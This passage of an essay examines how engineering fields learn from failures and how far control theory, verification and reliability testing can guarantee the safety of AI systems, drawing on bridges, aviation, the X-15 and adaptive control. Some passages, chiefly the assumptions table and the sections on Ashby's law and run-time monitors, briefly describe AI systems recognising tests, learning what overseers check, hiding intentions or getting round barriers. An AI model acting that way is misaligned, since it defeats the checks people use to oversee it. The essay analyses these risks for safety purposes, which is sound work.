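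Perrow's forecasting record is mixed. *Sudden Unexpected Death and the Mammalian Dive Response* quotes his 1984 estimate that the chance of a nuclear meltdown was "more like one chance in the next decade". Chernobyl followed two years later, but Downer notes that Perrow did not class it as a normal accident. Perrow also considered large aircraft complex and tightly coupled, but they have become far safer since.

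### High-reliability organisations

Researchers centred on the University of California, Berkeley, gave a more hopeful answer. From the 1980s they looked for what is common to organisations that do dangerous work but rarely have serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Crews practise constantly, partly because many of their members leave each year. The researchers also praised the carriers for keeping backups that an efficiency expert might remove.

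On this view, good organisation can compensate for a dangerous technology. *Why flying is safer than ever and what we can learn* (Clearfield and Tilcsik, 2018) similarly credits aviation's safety record to management and design more than to technological breakthroughs or strict government. Aircraft carriers are encouraging because they retain safety knowledge even as their crews change. But those crews mostly train for dangers the navy has met before, on ships that stay in service for decades.

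Backups can also create dangers. Downer cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's finding that false signals from safety devices and backup systems in the US missile-warning network nearly triggered nuclear wars. Downer does not reject the Berkeley group's work. He thinks many accidents, perhaps most, come from preventable organisational errors, but he denies that good organisation can prevent all accidents.

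### Why bridges failed about thirty years apart

Engineers Ireland's *The 30 year failure cycle* describes a 1970s study of 143 structural accidents by the civil engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker. They found a series of major bridge failures about 30 years apart: the Dee Bridge in 1847, the Tay Bridge in 1879, the Quebec Bridge in 1907 and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940. Two steel box girder bridges, in Wales and Australia, collapsed during construction in 1970. Each type of bridge had worked well until designers extended it beyond its safe limits.

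Henry Petroski, an engineer and historian, developed the idea in American Scientist (2004) and elsewhere. He described how an inspector who disliked the Dee Bridge's design approved it anyway, largely because so many similar bridges seemed to be working. The bridge was the longest of its kind, and it collapsed the next year.

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State is the clearest example of this process. In the nineteenth century, John Roebling studied the failures of earlier suspension bridges and added diagonal cables to his own to steady them in the wind. Later designers thought these cables unnecessary and left them out. They also had a more accurate theory of how the main cables stiffen the roadway, which seemed to justify a much lighter roadway. At Tacoma Narrows, the depth of the girders along the roadway was only 1/350 of the length of the main span, compared with 1/168 on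 the Golden Gate Bridge.

The engineers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge had allowed for the steady push of the wind but not for the way a thin roadway could move in it. On 7 November 1940, in a 42-mile-per-hour wind, the roadway began to twist. The twisting changed the airflow so that the air pushed in time with the motion, making each twist larger until the bridge broke up. The designers had used better theory to remove a reserve. That reserve had also protected earlier bridges against an effect missing from the theory, like the hidden corrosion in the steel hanger example.

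The proposed cause of the pattern is more convincing than its timing. Sibly and Walker chose a handful of failures from a long list, and the Tay Bridge does not fit well because none of its spans was longer than existing ones. Petroski expected another failure around 2000, probably of a cable-stayed bridge, in which straight cables run from the towers to the roadway. Instead, London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge, swayed so much under its first crowds that it closed after three days. Its designers had allowed for the vertical force of people's steps but not the smaller sideways force. Petroski counted this as the predicted failure, although the bridge did not fall down. When a road bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, he told Discover that it "might still be in the range". His prediction is hard to refute because so many different events could meet it.

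According to Discover's *The man who predicted the bridge collapse kind of*, the proposed reason for the interval is that a new generation of engineers takes about 30 years to replace the old one and then ignores its lessons. Petroski thought that better theories and computer models would not end such failures, because success makes people overconfident. In a 2006 article for the steel-construction institute AISC, he put the next such failure around 2030. Rapid progress may make forgetting worse. In *Case Histories and the Study of Structural Failures* (1995), Petroski found that engineers seemed to pay least attention to past failures during long periods of great technical change.

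### Normal and radical design

The aeronautical engineer and historian Walter Vincenti distinguished normal design from radical design. In normal design, engineers already know how the device works and roughly how to arrange its parts, so they can concentrate on improving it. In radical design, they don't know the right arrangement and may not know whether the device will work. They first try to make something good enough to deserve further development.

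Fields can move from radical designs to settled ones. Invention & Technology's *How Did It Become Obvious That An Airplane Should Be Inherently Stable?* reports that aeronautics students in the late 1930s learned as a settled fact that an aeroplane should return to steady flight by itself after a gust. This had not been obvious to the first aircraft builders, and pilots had to correct the Wright brothers' aircraft constantly. Once designers agreed on such basic requirements, a lesson from one company's aircraft was more likely to apply to another's. The turbojet also began as a radical design, and the decades of fine-tuning that LeCun described came only after engineers had settled on its basic arrangement.

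The Tacoma Narrows collapse shows the risk of relying too much on Vincenti's distinction between normal and radical design. The bridge's designers believed they were doing normal design, since they were only making a familiar type of bridge more slender. But a series of small changes had taken them into conditions that their theory did not cover.

### How Boeing lost safety knowledge

A company can also lose safety knowledge it already has. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software to push the nose down if a sensor indicated the aircraft was close to stalling. The software used only one sensor at a time, and in both crashes a false reading made it push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.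 Aircraft designers had long known the danger of relying on a single sensor, and Boeing's KC-46 military tanker had a similar system that used two.

The MAX also differed from its predecessors more than it seemed to. Boeing wanted it to handle like an older 737 so that pilots would need little retraining, and the FAA approved it as a modification of the existing type. Downer points out that regulators can demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a light modification but can never define the difference exactly. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more crashes over its lifetime if the problem wasn't corrected, but the aircraft kept flying until the second crash.

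Workers lacked even simpler knowledge when they left the four bolts out of the 737 MAX panel that blew out in January 2024. US investigators found that only one of the 24 people on the factory's door team had ever opened such a panel, called a door plug, and he was on holiday at the time.

Downer, writing soon after the accident, called securing bolts "about the lowest-hanging fruit of high-reliability engineering". He warned against drawing large conclusions from a few cases but suspected that business managers had gained influence at Boeing at the expense of engineers. The effects of the managers' decisions might take decades to appear, because the choices that keep airliners safe concern very rare events. His suspicion is hard to check because an airliner's current safety record depends partly on work engineers did long ago. LERA's *Instability in the Aerospace Industry* quotes an earlier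 warning from a trade magazine that aerospace companies had, often unknowingly, lost core abilities by laying off experienced staff.

### The conditions and how far AI meets them

Taken together, these accounts suggest five conditions under which failures make a technology safer:

- The design stays stable. After the Chernobyl and Fukushima disasters, nuclear experts stressed how different those reactors were from others. If they were right, other operators were safer from those particular accidents but also had less to learn from them.
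- Many similar units are in service. Suppose a fault appears once in 10 million flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would reveal it in about three years on average. Fourteen Concordes, each flying 1,000 hours a year, would take about 700 years.
- Failures are survivable. In the 1990s researchers found that a bacterium altered to turn plant waste into alcohol killed wheat in living soil, a danger that tests in sterile soil would have missed. Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, thinks it might have spread out of control if anyone had released it. Other scientists dispute the danger, but nobody could have grounded the bacterium like a Comet.
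- Investigations are honest. Companies have to pay for research into accidents and near misses and accept findings that they were at fault.
- Change is slow enough for people to learn. Several slender suspension bridges had moved in the wind during the 1930s, but engineers were still disagreeing about the remedy when Tacoma Narrows collapsed.

Wide use is the condition that frontier AI appears to meet best. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and copies of a model share the same weights, so rare faults can be found quickly if users recognise them. Failures have been survivable so far, though Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to end. The design is only partly stable. Most developers still use the transformer, a type of network introduced in 2017, but they keep changing the training, the weights and the tools a model can use. Outside experts have investigated some incidents, such as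 the attack on Hugging Face, but no international rules require a full investigation as they do after an airline crash. AI clearly does not meet the condition of slow change, since developers usually replace a model within a year.

### Objections from aviation and nuclear power

Aviation has adopted some radical changes. Fielding, in *What can go wrong?*, agrees that aircraft designers tend to trust proven arrangements but lists the jet engine among many revolutionary changes. Another is fly-by-wire, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. The generation of airliners with this technology has the lowest fatal accident rate of any generation, which seems to contradict the claim that innovation makes aircraft less safe.

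Downer replies that airliner manufacturers adopted fly-by-wire and composites only after air forces had used them for decades. This overstates the delay for fly-by-wire. The F-16, the first production fighter to rely entirely on electronic controls, first flew in 1974, and the Airbus A320 began carrying passengers with its own version in 1988. By replying this way, Downer also concedes that a field can absorb a radical change if people first gain experience with it in a setting where they accept more risk, as air forces did for airlines.

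The later history of fly-by-wire supports both sides. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people on board. According to *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking*, manufacturers had led crews to believe that such an aircraft could not stall. In late 2025 Airbus found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in the A320's flight controls. The problem affected a recent software version in one type of flight-control computer, and most of the roughly 6,000 affected aircraft only had to return to the earlier version. Learmount (2025), in *Solar radiation and aircraft electronics*, reports that airlines had corrected all but about 100 within days. A software change had introduced a new, unknown vulnerability into an aircraft with decades of service, but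 one correction worked for most of the affected aircraft because they shared a design.

Another objection is that many accidents happen because people ignored warnings. The New Atlantis' *If the Reagan Airport crash was “waiting to happen”* argues that this is surprisingly common in aviation. If so, using existing knowledge better might prevent more deaths than being more cautious about new designs. Downer can accept this for accidents that someone foresaw, but after a crash people may remember the correct warnings and forget the many false ones.

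Industries also have some choice over whether their designs are stable and their failures survivable. The Breakthrough Institute's *Wide-Body Aircraft* argues that the nuclear industry could learn as aircraft makers do if it built much smaller reactors in large numbers. That would give operators more experience with each design, and a failure in a small reactor might do less harm. The industry would still have to build the same design for many years, even when a better one became available.

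## What control theory assumes, and how far learning systems meet it

An aircraft maker that changes its designs slowly can rely on decades of experience with similar ones. Control engineers can also sometimes prove that a machine, new or familiar, will stay under control even if it differs from their model of it. This lets them allow for some unknown factors without identifying them. But every such proof depends on assumptions about the machine, and learning systems violate several of them.

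### Feedback and a missing lag

A feedback controller measures what a system is doing and acts on the difference from what the system should be doing, as a thermostat does with a heater. Engineers call the controlled system, such as an aircraft, the plant. The loop of measurement and correction is stable if disturbances die out and unstable if the corrections make them grow. In an unfamiliar shower, for example, the water takes a few seconds to warm up, so people turn the tap too far, scald themselves and then turn it too far the other way.

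Suppose a motor turns a radio dish. For each degree that the dish is off target, the controller orders a turning speed of k degrees per second, and k is called the gain. The angle of the dish is the sum of its speed over time, which engineers write as 1/s. The motor takes about a second to reach a new speed, and the sensor takes about a second to register a new angle. Engineers write each of these lags as 1/(s+1), so the whole loop is

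k / (s(s+1)²)

If the dish swings back and forth, these delays make the corrections late. At a frequency of 1 radian per second (one swing every 6.3 seconds), the corrections arrive exactly half a swing late and push the dish the wrong way. The rest of the loop halves the size of a signal at that frequency, so a gain of k = 2 is just enough to keep the dish swinging at a constant size. The swings grow if the gain is higher, while at k = 1 they die out, each about a third the size of the one before.

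The gain of the loop with k = 1 could therefore double before the loop became unstable, so its gain margin is 2. Gain margin is one kind of stability margin, which is the controller's equivalent of a structure's safety factor. A stability margin measures how far a plant may differ from its model before the feedback loop becomes unstable.

Now suppose the sensor also contains a noise filter that the designers left out of their model, and that it adds another one-second lag. The loop is really k/(s(s+1)³). Corrections are now half a swing late at a lower frequency, where the rest of the loop weakens the signal less, and the limit on k falls from 2 to 8/9:

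| Gain | Margin in the designers' model | Real margin | What the dish does |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 2 | 0.89 | Swings grow by about a fifth every ten seconds |
| k = 0.5 | 4 | 1.78 | Swings die out |

The more cautious controller survives a fault its designers never thought of, but it takes longer to point the dish. A gain margin of 2 would have covered a motor that turned the dish nearly twice as fast as expected, but it did not cover the filter, which changed the loop's timing as well as its gain.

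### What the small-gain condition guarantees

The small-gain theorem, which George Zames published in the 1960s, covers errors in strength and timing together. In words, a disturbance dies out if it gets smaller each time it goes round a loop. Let Δ be the relative error in the model at some frequency, and let T be the size of the dish's swing divided by the size of a swing in its commands. If the loop is stable without the error, and the error is not itself something that grows without limit, the real loop is stable whenever

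|T| × |Δ| < 1 at every frequency

For the forgotten filter, this product never exceeds about 0.6 when k = 0.5. If the designers had known how large the error could be, they could have proved this controller safe without knowing that the error was a filter. At k = 1 the product reaches 1.7, so the theorem doesn't guarantee stability. Some loops that fail this test are still stable, but this one is not.

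Robustness of this kind is the best available way to handle unknown factors, because one proof covers every error below a certain size. But the theorem doesn't give that size, so engineers have to get it from measurements and experience with similar plants, which they lack for a radically new plant.

### Six assumptions and three kinds of AI

Most guarantees in control theory depend on some version of the six assumptions below. The table gives a judgment of how well each assumption holds when the controlled system is a neural network with fixed weights, a model that keeps learning in use, or a hypothetical superintelligence.

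| Assumption | Fixed neural network | Model that learns in use | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers know the plant's structure and can bound the error in their model | Partly: developers know every weight, but have no simple model that predicts behaviour | Less: each update can make the bound wrong | No known way to find a bound |
| The plant changes slowly | Yes, though its users and tools change | Only if developers limit how fast it learns | Not if it can redesign itself |
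| The controller can measure the plant's state or work it out | Partly: developers can record everything but interpret little | Partly, and the meaning of a measurement may change | Doubtful, especially if it hides its intentions |
| The target is measurable | For narrow tasks | For narrow tasks, and learning may exploit errors in the measure | Not for a goal as broad as human welfare |
| The controller is fast and strong enough | Usually, since people can stop the program | Usually, while people control the computers | Doubtful once it has resources of its own |
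| The plant does not respond strategically | Mostly, but some models recognise tests | Less: it may learn what its overseers check | No, if its goals conflict with theirs |

AI developers know their plant more precisely than aircraft engineers know theirs. They can copy a network exactly, whereas no two aircraft are identical. But aircraft engineers can predict most of what matters from a few equations, and AI developers have nothing similar. The plant also includes whatever the controlled system acts on, which for a language model with internet access means other people's computers and the people who use them.

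The assumption that nothing acts strategically against the controller is easy to overlook because older controlled systems met it. Wind, for example, does not adapt to exploit an autopilot's weaknesses. Control theorists have methods for strategic opponents, such as a missile and an aircraft trying to outmanoeuvre each other, but these methods require a model of the opponent's goals and capabilities.

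When an assumption fails, the proof no longer applies, but the machine may still be safe. James Watt's steam-engine governor, which kept an engine at a steady speed, had been in use for about 80 years when James Clerk Maxwell analysed the stability of governors in 1868. Until then, engineers had relied on trial and error, as most AI developers do now.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Some people think a general law makes it impossible for humans to control a superintelligence. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, set out this law in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He used "variety" for the number of different possibilities open to something. Suppose a regulator faces 12 possible disturbances and has 3 possible responses, and that, for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. However well the regulator chooses, at least 12/3 = 4 different outcomes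 remain possible. In general,

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

The regulator can therefore hold the outcome to a single value only if it has at least as many responses as there are disturbances. Ashby summed this up as "only variety can destroy variety". A superintelligence would have more options than the people overseeing it, which may seem to imply that they could never keep it under control. Landry and Ellen reach a similar conclusion.

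The law does not support this. The overseers only need the outcome to be acceptable, and all four remaining outcomes might be. The calculation also assumes that different disturbances have different effects, and a barrier can make this false. Ashby's example was the tortoise's shell, which protects the animal from many kinds of bites and blows without a separate response to each. Similarly, disconnecting a computer from the internet blocks every plan that requires a connection. People can also increase their own variety by using other machines as regulators.

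Having enough variety does not guarantee control either, because a regulator must also know which response is right and make it in time. The law of requisite variety does not settle whether people can build a barrier that a superintelligence could not get round, since that depends on the particular barrier.

### The X-15 and the first adaptive controllers

The closest historical test of control theory on learning systems is adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts its own settings while it operates. The idea came largely from aviation, where moving a control surface has much more effect in dense air than in thin air, so a gain that suits low altitude is too weak at high altitude.

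The X-15 was an American rocket plane that made 199 flights from 1959 to 1968 and flew higher than 350,000 feet. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that it monitored its output for oscillations of about one every two seconds, the first sign of instability. It lowered the gain when it detected them and raised it otherwise. The dish's controller would be doing the same if it increased k until the dish began to swing, then reduced it slightly. Pilots generally rated this aircraft as highly as the two with fixed gains, or higher, but the method deliberately used up nearly all of the gain margin.

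On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew this aircraft to about 266,000 feet. Barshi, Statler and Orr report in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* that an experiment in a wing-tip pod began arcing a minute after launch and disturbed the electrical system for nearly three minutes. The aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spin at nearly five times the speed of sound. Adams came out of the spin in an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to drive the control surfaces back and forth as fast and as far as they could go. The loads from this broke up the aircraft within another 17 seconds, and Adams was killed.

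Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. Adams could probably have prevented the oscillation by switching the system off when he took manual control. NASA had also not required tests of the experimental equipment in flight conditions. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) adds that failures in the power supply and instruments affected his decisions. The adaptive controller was therefore one cause among several, but it was the one that made the dive end in the aircraft's break-up. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls this the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Few crewed vehicles have used the technology, so this record is weak evidence of how safe it is.

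### The stability proofs and their counterexample

Engineers in the 1950s had adaptive rules that seemed sensible but no proof that they were stable. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) describes the "MIT rule" of 1958, which adjusted a setting in whichever direction reduced the error. Developers train neural networks on the same principle. The MIT rule could make the system it controlled unstable, especially when the adjustment lagged behind the error.

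Later theorists instead looked for a quantity, rather like energy, that could never increase. In the simplest case, a single error x grows or shrinks at an unknown rate a, and a control action u pushes on it:

dx/dt = ax + u

The controller uses u = −θx, where θ is its gain, and raises the gain at the rate dθ/dt = x². Now take the quantity

V = x² + (θ − a − 1)²

The rate of change of V is dV/dt = −2x², which is never positive, so V can't grow and the error must go to zero whatever the value of a. The controller doesn't need to identify a, because θ can settle at any sufficiently large value. This is encouraging for AI because it means a learning system can be provably safe before it has an accurate model of its environment.

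Around 1980 several groups proved similar results for a broad class of plants. Their designers still had to know certain things beforehand:

- how many variables it takes to describe the plant;
- how directly the control action affects the output;
- whether a push makes the output rise or fall;
- that the plant has no internal motion that grows unseen while the output stays on target.

The designer had to know the form of the equations already, and only the values of certain numbers in them could be unknown. In 1982, Charles Rohrs and colleagues simulated cases where the designer had the form wrong. The designer thought the plant was 2/(s+1), but it also contained the factor 229/(s²+30s+229). Engineers often ignore fast, well-damped responses like this one, but it made the loop unstable at any feedback gain above about 17. A small oscillating disturbance could make the adaptive gain drift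 past that limit.

The radio dish shows how such a drift happens. Suppose its designers leave out both lags and use the simple adaptive controller above, starting with a gain of 1. A steady wind pushes the dish by 0.01 degrees per second, so the error never reaches zero. Since x² is never negative, the gain can only rise. The controller appears to work perfectly for about six and a half hours, until the gain passes 2 and the dish starts to swing. The swings increase the error, which raises the gain faster.

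Annaswamy and Fradkov describe a related fault called bursting. If a controller's commands hardly vary, it gets little information about the plant, and small disturbances can make its settings drift unnoticed. Eventually the output swings wildly for a short time. The swings give the controller the information it lacked, so it corrects its settings, and the output is calm until the next burst.

### How the theory recovered

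Theorists found several remedies in the 1980s. One was to stop adapting when the error is small enough to be noise. If the dish's controller ignores errors below 0.012 degrees, a wind of 0.01 degrees per second no longer raises the gain. But a wind three times as strong still does, and the gain passes 2 in about 43 minutes. Another remedy was to keep the gain within a fixed range. A ceiling of 1.5 works in any wind if the real limit is 2. But with the forgotten filter, the limit is 8/9, and even the starting gain is too high.

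Designers can also vary the commands enough for the controller to keep learning. The variation has to be large compared with the disturbances, but it also disturbs the plant. In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described this conflict between probing an unfamiliar plant to learn about it and controlling it cautiously.

Researchers repaired the theory, but with narrower guarantees. The early theorems showed that the error would vanish in a plant without disturbances. The robust ones show that it will stay within limits that depend on the size of the disturbances, so someone has to know that size. Rohrs and colleagues found the fault in a simulation, so this lesson, unlike the one from the X-15, involved no deaths.

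Dydek and colleagues tested a modern controller in a simulation of Adams's flight. They represented the electrical fault by removing 80% of one control surface's effect. The simulated MH-96 lost control, but the new controller recovered, and they conclude that with such a controller all of the roughly 200 flights would have been safe. That conclusion is too strong, because their design explicitly allows for control surfaces that lose some of their effect or reach the end of their travel, and an engineer in 1967 would not have known to allow for these particular faults. Their simulation also did not reproduce some reported events, such as Adams's recovery from the spin.

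These methods don't carry over easily to modern AI. The controller for the X-15 has to follow five fast-changing quantities, two angles and three rates of rotation, while a large language model's state consists of millions of numbers. Theorists have proved the stability of some controllers that contain neural networks, but Annaswamy and Fradkov note that most of these proofs are for networks in which only the last layer learns. When the earlier layers learn too, as they do in training a frontier model, the error no longer depends on the weights in a simple way, and very few proofs exist.

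### Barriers and backup controllers

If nobody can prove that a learning system will do its job well, it may still be possible to prove that it can't enter a dangerous state. A barrier certificate is a formula that is positive in safe states, negative in dangerous ones, and can't fall below zero under the permitted actions. Suppose a car is d metres from a wall, moves at v metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs v²/10 metres to stop, so the certificate is

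h = d − v²/10

At 20 metres per second, the car has to start braking 40 metres from the wall. A small program can let a neural network drive freely and apply the brakes only when h reaches zero. The program's designers don't need to understand the network, but they do need to know how quickly the car can brake. On a wet road where it can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, the car needs 67 metres to stop, so the certificate is wrong.

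Run-time assurance pairs a complicated controller with a monitor and a simple backup. F-16 fighters carry a system that takes over and pulls up when the pilot is about to hit the ground, and the US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. The method suits aircraft because the danger is easy to define and flying upright and level is a safe fallback. A chatbot can usually stop safely, but an AI agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records may do harm.

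The monitor must also detect when the system meets inputs unlike those it was trained on. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, warns that no method is guaranteed to detect everything new. In an experiment with Guyer, he trained a network on six classes of image and then showed it four others. The network's internal representation separated most of the unfamiliar images from the familiar ones, but some fell among the familiar ones, where a monitor relying on that representation would have missed them. Training on much more varied data produces better representations, but still does not guarantee that every new input will be detected.

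Yuya Miyaoka and Masaki Inoue applied the barrier idea to a language model in *CBF-LLM* (2024). A second network scores the text written so far, and a filter removes any next word that would bring the score too close to the forbidden range. Here h comes from another learning system, whereas for a car it comes from the physics of braking. The filter keeps the score within bounds, but the text is harmless only if the second network scores it correctly.

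### Proving things about neural networks

Other researchers try to prove statements about the network itself. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford tested their method on 45 small networks designed to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding. Each network had 300 artificial neurons. Each neuron is either on or off for a given input, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations. The method ruled out large groups of combinations at once, so it didn't have to check nearly all of them individually. It proved several properties, including that a network would give the right kind of advice whenever another aircraft was in a certain region. It also found a case where one network violated a required property.

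Faster methods calculate a range for each neuron instead, but they lose precision. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, a method that treats each term separately calculates that x − x lies between −1 and 1, although it is always zero. Such errors build up from layer to layer, so the methods have to split the problem into many smaller cases to get useful answers.

By 2025, the best verification tools could handle image classifiers with millions of weights, and in an annual competition they had proved some properties of one with 138 million. Frontier models are often thousands of times larger. The properties were also modest, typically that the network will not change its answer if every pixel in a particular picture changes by less than a small amount. This doesn't establish that the answer is right, or that the network is reliable on other pictures.

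Size may become less of a problem as computers and methods improve, but a proof also needs a precise statement to prove. Dietterich proposes a substitute for cases where nobody can write down the correct behaviour. If x₁ and x₂ are two neighbouring training examples, and f is the function that the network has learned, a verifier looks for the mixture α between 0 and 1 that gives the largest value of

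|f(αx₁ + (1−α)x₂) − (αf(x₁) + (1−α)f(x₂))|

A large value means the network does something surprising between two cases it has seen. Developers then find the right answer for that point, add it to the training data and repeat. This works well for a curve on a graph. For a self-driving car, the method has to mix descriptions of traffic scenes, such as the positions and speeds of the cars, because a mixture of two camera images is not a real scene. Dietterich also doubts that existing verification methods will work on networks of realistic size.

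Such a check is desirable because the usual guarantees of machine learning hold only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data. If users concentrate on cases that the data covered poorly, the system's error can be arbitrarily large. In control theory terms, the designers have no bound on their model's error under distribution shift.

### Control theory for language models

Perrier (2025) argues in *Out of Control* that alignment research needs the formal methods of control theory, because most alignment results are observations about particular models and are hard to generalise. He divides an AI system into ten layers, from computer chips to society, so that researchers can state where each safety measure acts and how it affects the others. For instance, a filter on a model's output may be useless if the training data undermine it.

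To illustrate this, he connects two layers in a toy model. Training changes the weights w by an update u plus some noise ξ, and a safety score y depends on the weights and more noise, v:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − uₜ + ξₜ

yₜ = c·wₜ + vₜ

The known numbers c describe how each weight affects the score. Standard control theory then gives the best update for keeping the score near its target without changing the weights more than necessary.

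A real network is not linear like this, because the effect of each weight depends on the others. Suppose the score depends on a single weight as y = w − w²/4. Near w = 0, raising the weight slightly raises the score by about the same amount, so the linear model predicts that raising the weight by 4 will raise the score by 4. Instead, the score ends up where it started. Developers can avoid this mistake by taking small steps and measuring after each one, as they already do in training, but they then lose the long-range guarantee that was the reason for using control theory.

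Perrier accepts that absolute guarantees may be out of reach for language models. He wants methods that account for randomness explicitly and give safety bounds that hold with high probability, and he thinks even a rough estimate of how uncertain the control is would improve risk assessments. This approach is reasonable for variation that developers can measure, but it leaves out unknown factors. His toy model also needs a score that measures safety correctly.

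Measurements of real models suggest that control by text is still loose. In *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), Aman Bhargava and colleagues treated a language model as the system to be controlled and the prompt as the control input. They found that short, carefully chosen additions to a prompt could sometimes make the least likely next word the most likely. This could help developers steer a model, but users who want to misuse it have access to the same input.

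### Safety as the control of a whole organisation

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses the ideas of control theory without its equations. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that accidents happen when the people and machines responsible for a system fail to keep it within safe limits, often when no part has broken. In Dietterich's summary of her view, the controller includes the companies that build and run the system, its regulators and elected politicians. The disturbances include budget cuts and staff losses as well as unexpected faults, and a system tends to drift towards its safe limits unless someone corrects it.

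An analyst using her method asks who can take each action that matters for safety, and what information they need. An action can go wrong if someone fails to take it, takes it when it is harmful, takes it too early or too late, or stops it at the wrong moment.

In the X-15 accident, controllers on the ground saw their data become erratic a minute after launch. They acknowledged Adams's report of warning lights, and one of them noticed that he was having trouble with the controls. But the flight controller kept reassuring him, the last time 36 seconds before he reported a spin. Ground control had the information and the power to call off the flight but did not do so. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had called it off when the malfunctions became clear.

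This approach suits AI because it doesn't need a mathematical model of the network. It can reveal that nobody at a company has the authority to stop a training run, or that reports from users never reach the people who train the next model. But it can't replace the proofs, because nobody can calculate how many safety staff a company may lose before it becomes unstable, the way engineers can calculate the limit on k. An organisation is also a slow controller, taking days or months to respond. Dietterich therefore wants developers to keep their simulations, data and design tools ready after release, so they can redesign a system quickly when they find a new hazard.

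### Guaranteed Safe AI and the objections to it

The most ambitious attempt to extend formal guarantees is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others. They propose that an AI system should come with three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are unacceptable;
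- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or that the probability of its not doing so is below a stated limit.

Nobody would need to understand or trust the AI. It could write its own proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The checking program can also be small enough for people to inspect. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for a programme to develop the idea.

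Most of the objections are about the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that mathematical proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has a model of the physical world good enough to prove the claims people care about most. To prove that a new molecule will not hurt anyone, a verifier would need a model of the whole human body. Even if a certificate puts the chance of disaster very low, most of the real risk may come from errors in the world model, a point Bostrom made about such calculations in general. LeCun's proposed guardrails have the same weakness.

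Supporters of the approach reply that the model needn't be complete. It can allow for a range of possibilities wherever scientists are unsure, just as the small-gain condition allows for every error below a certain size. The verifier would then reject an action if it might be harmful under any of those possibilities. This helps with uncertainties the modellers know about, but it would also make the system very cautious, and in a field like medicine it might be able to do very little.

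Proofs are most useful where people built the system's surroundings and know the rules. In 2009, Australian researchers completed a proof that the core of an operating system called seL4, about 8,700 lines of code, does exactly what its specification requires. The proof took roughly 20 person-years. Similar work on the software that isolates AI agents could close some of the leaks that LeCun blamed for the attack on Hugging Face, but the proof would hold only if the hardware works as described. In 2014, researchers found that a program could change data it had no access to by repeatedly reading memory cells until electrical interference flipped bits in neighbouring cells.

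## What tests and operating experience can prove about a changing system

Engineers who can't prove that a machine is safe can still run it and count its failures. They don't need to understand how it works, which makes this method attractive for neural networks. But past failures predict future ones only if the machine and its use stay much the same, and showing that a failure is very rare takes a very long time.

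### What a failure-free test establishes

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is

e^(−λt)

After t hours without a failure, a tester can rule out any rate so high that the clean run would have been a fluke. Statisticians usually call something a fluke if its chance is below 5%. Setting e^(−λt) to 0.05 gives λt = 3.0, so the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most

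3/t

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing could still have an average failure rate of once every 333 hours. To show that it fails less than once in a billion hours, the standard for critical systems on airliners, the tester needs three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. One failure during the test raises the total needed to 4.7 billion hours.

### Why testing cannot certify the most critical software

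In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined how well testing can measure the reliability of computers that control aircraft and nuclear reactors. If a system had a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers running ten copies at once would wait about 114,000 years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait about 114 years, but such systems cost so much that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

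Slow systems are easier to test this way, because the tester needs a certain number of inputs rather than a certain number of hours. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second. If a system received one input a day in use, and a tester could run each input in a tenth of a second, the same test would take about 16 months. An AI model that makes one important decision a day could be tested this quickly only if the tester could also check each answer quickly, and Butler and Finelli point out that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

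Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a different calculation. An observer who starts with no opinion about a system's reliability and sees it run for t hours without a failure should give it only a 50% chance of running another t hours without one. To expect a billion failure-free hours after a short test, the observer would need strong reasons from outside the test.

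They went through the reasons that engineers usually give. One is that the developers used a good method. If a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the chance that it succeeds next time is

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

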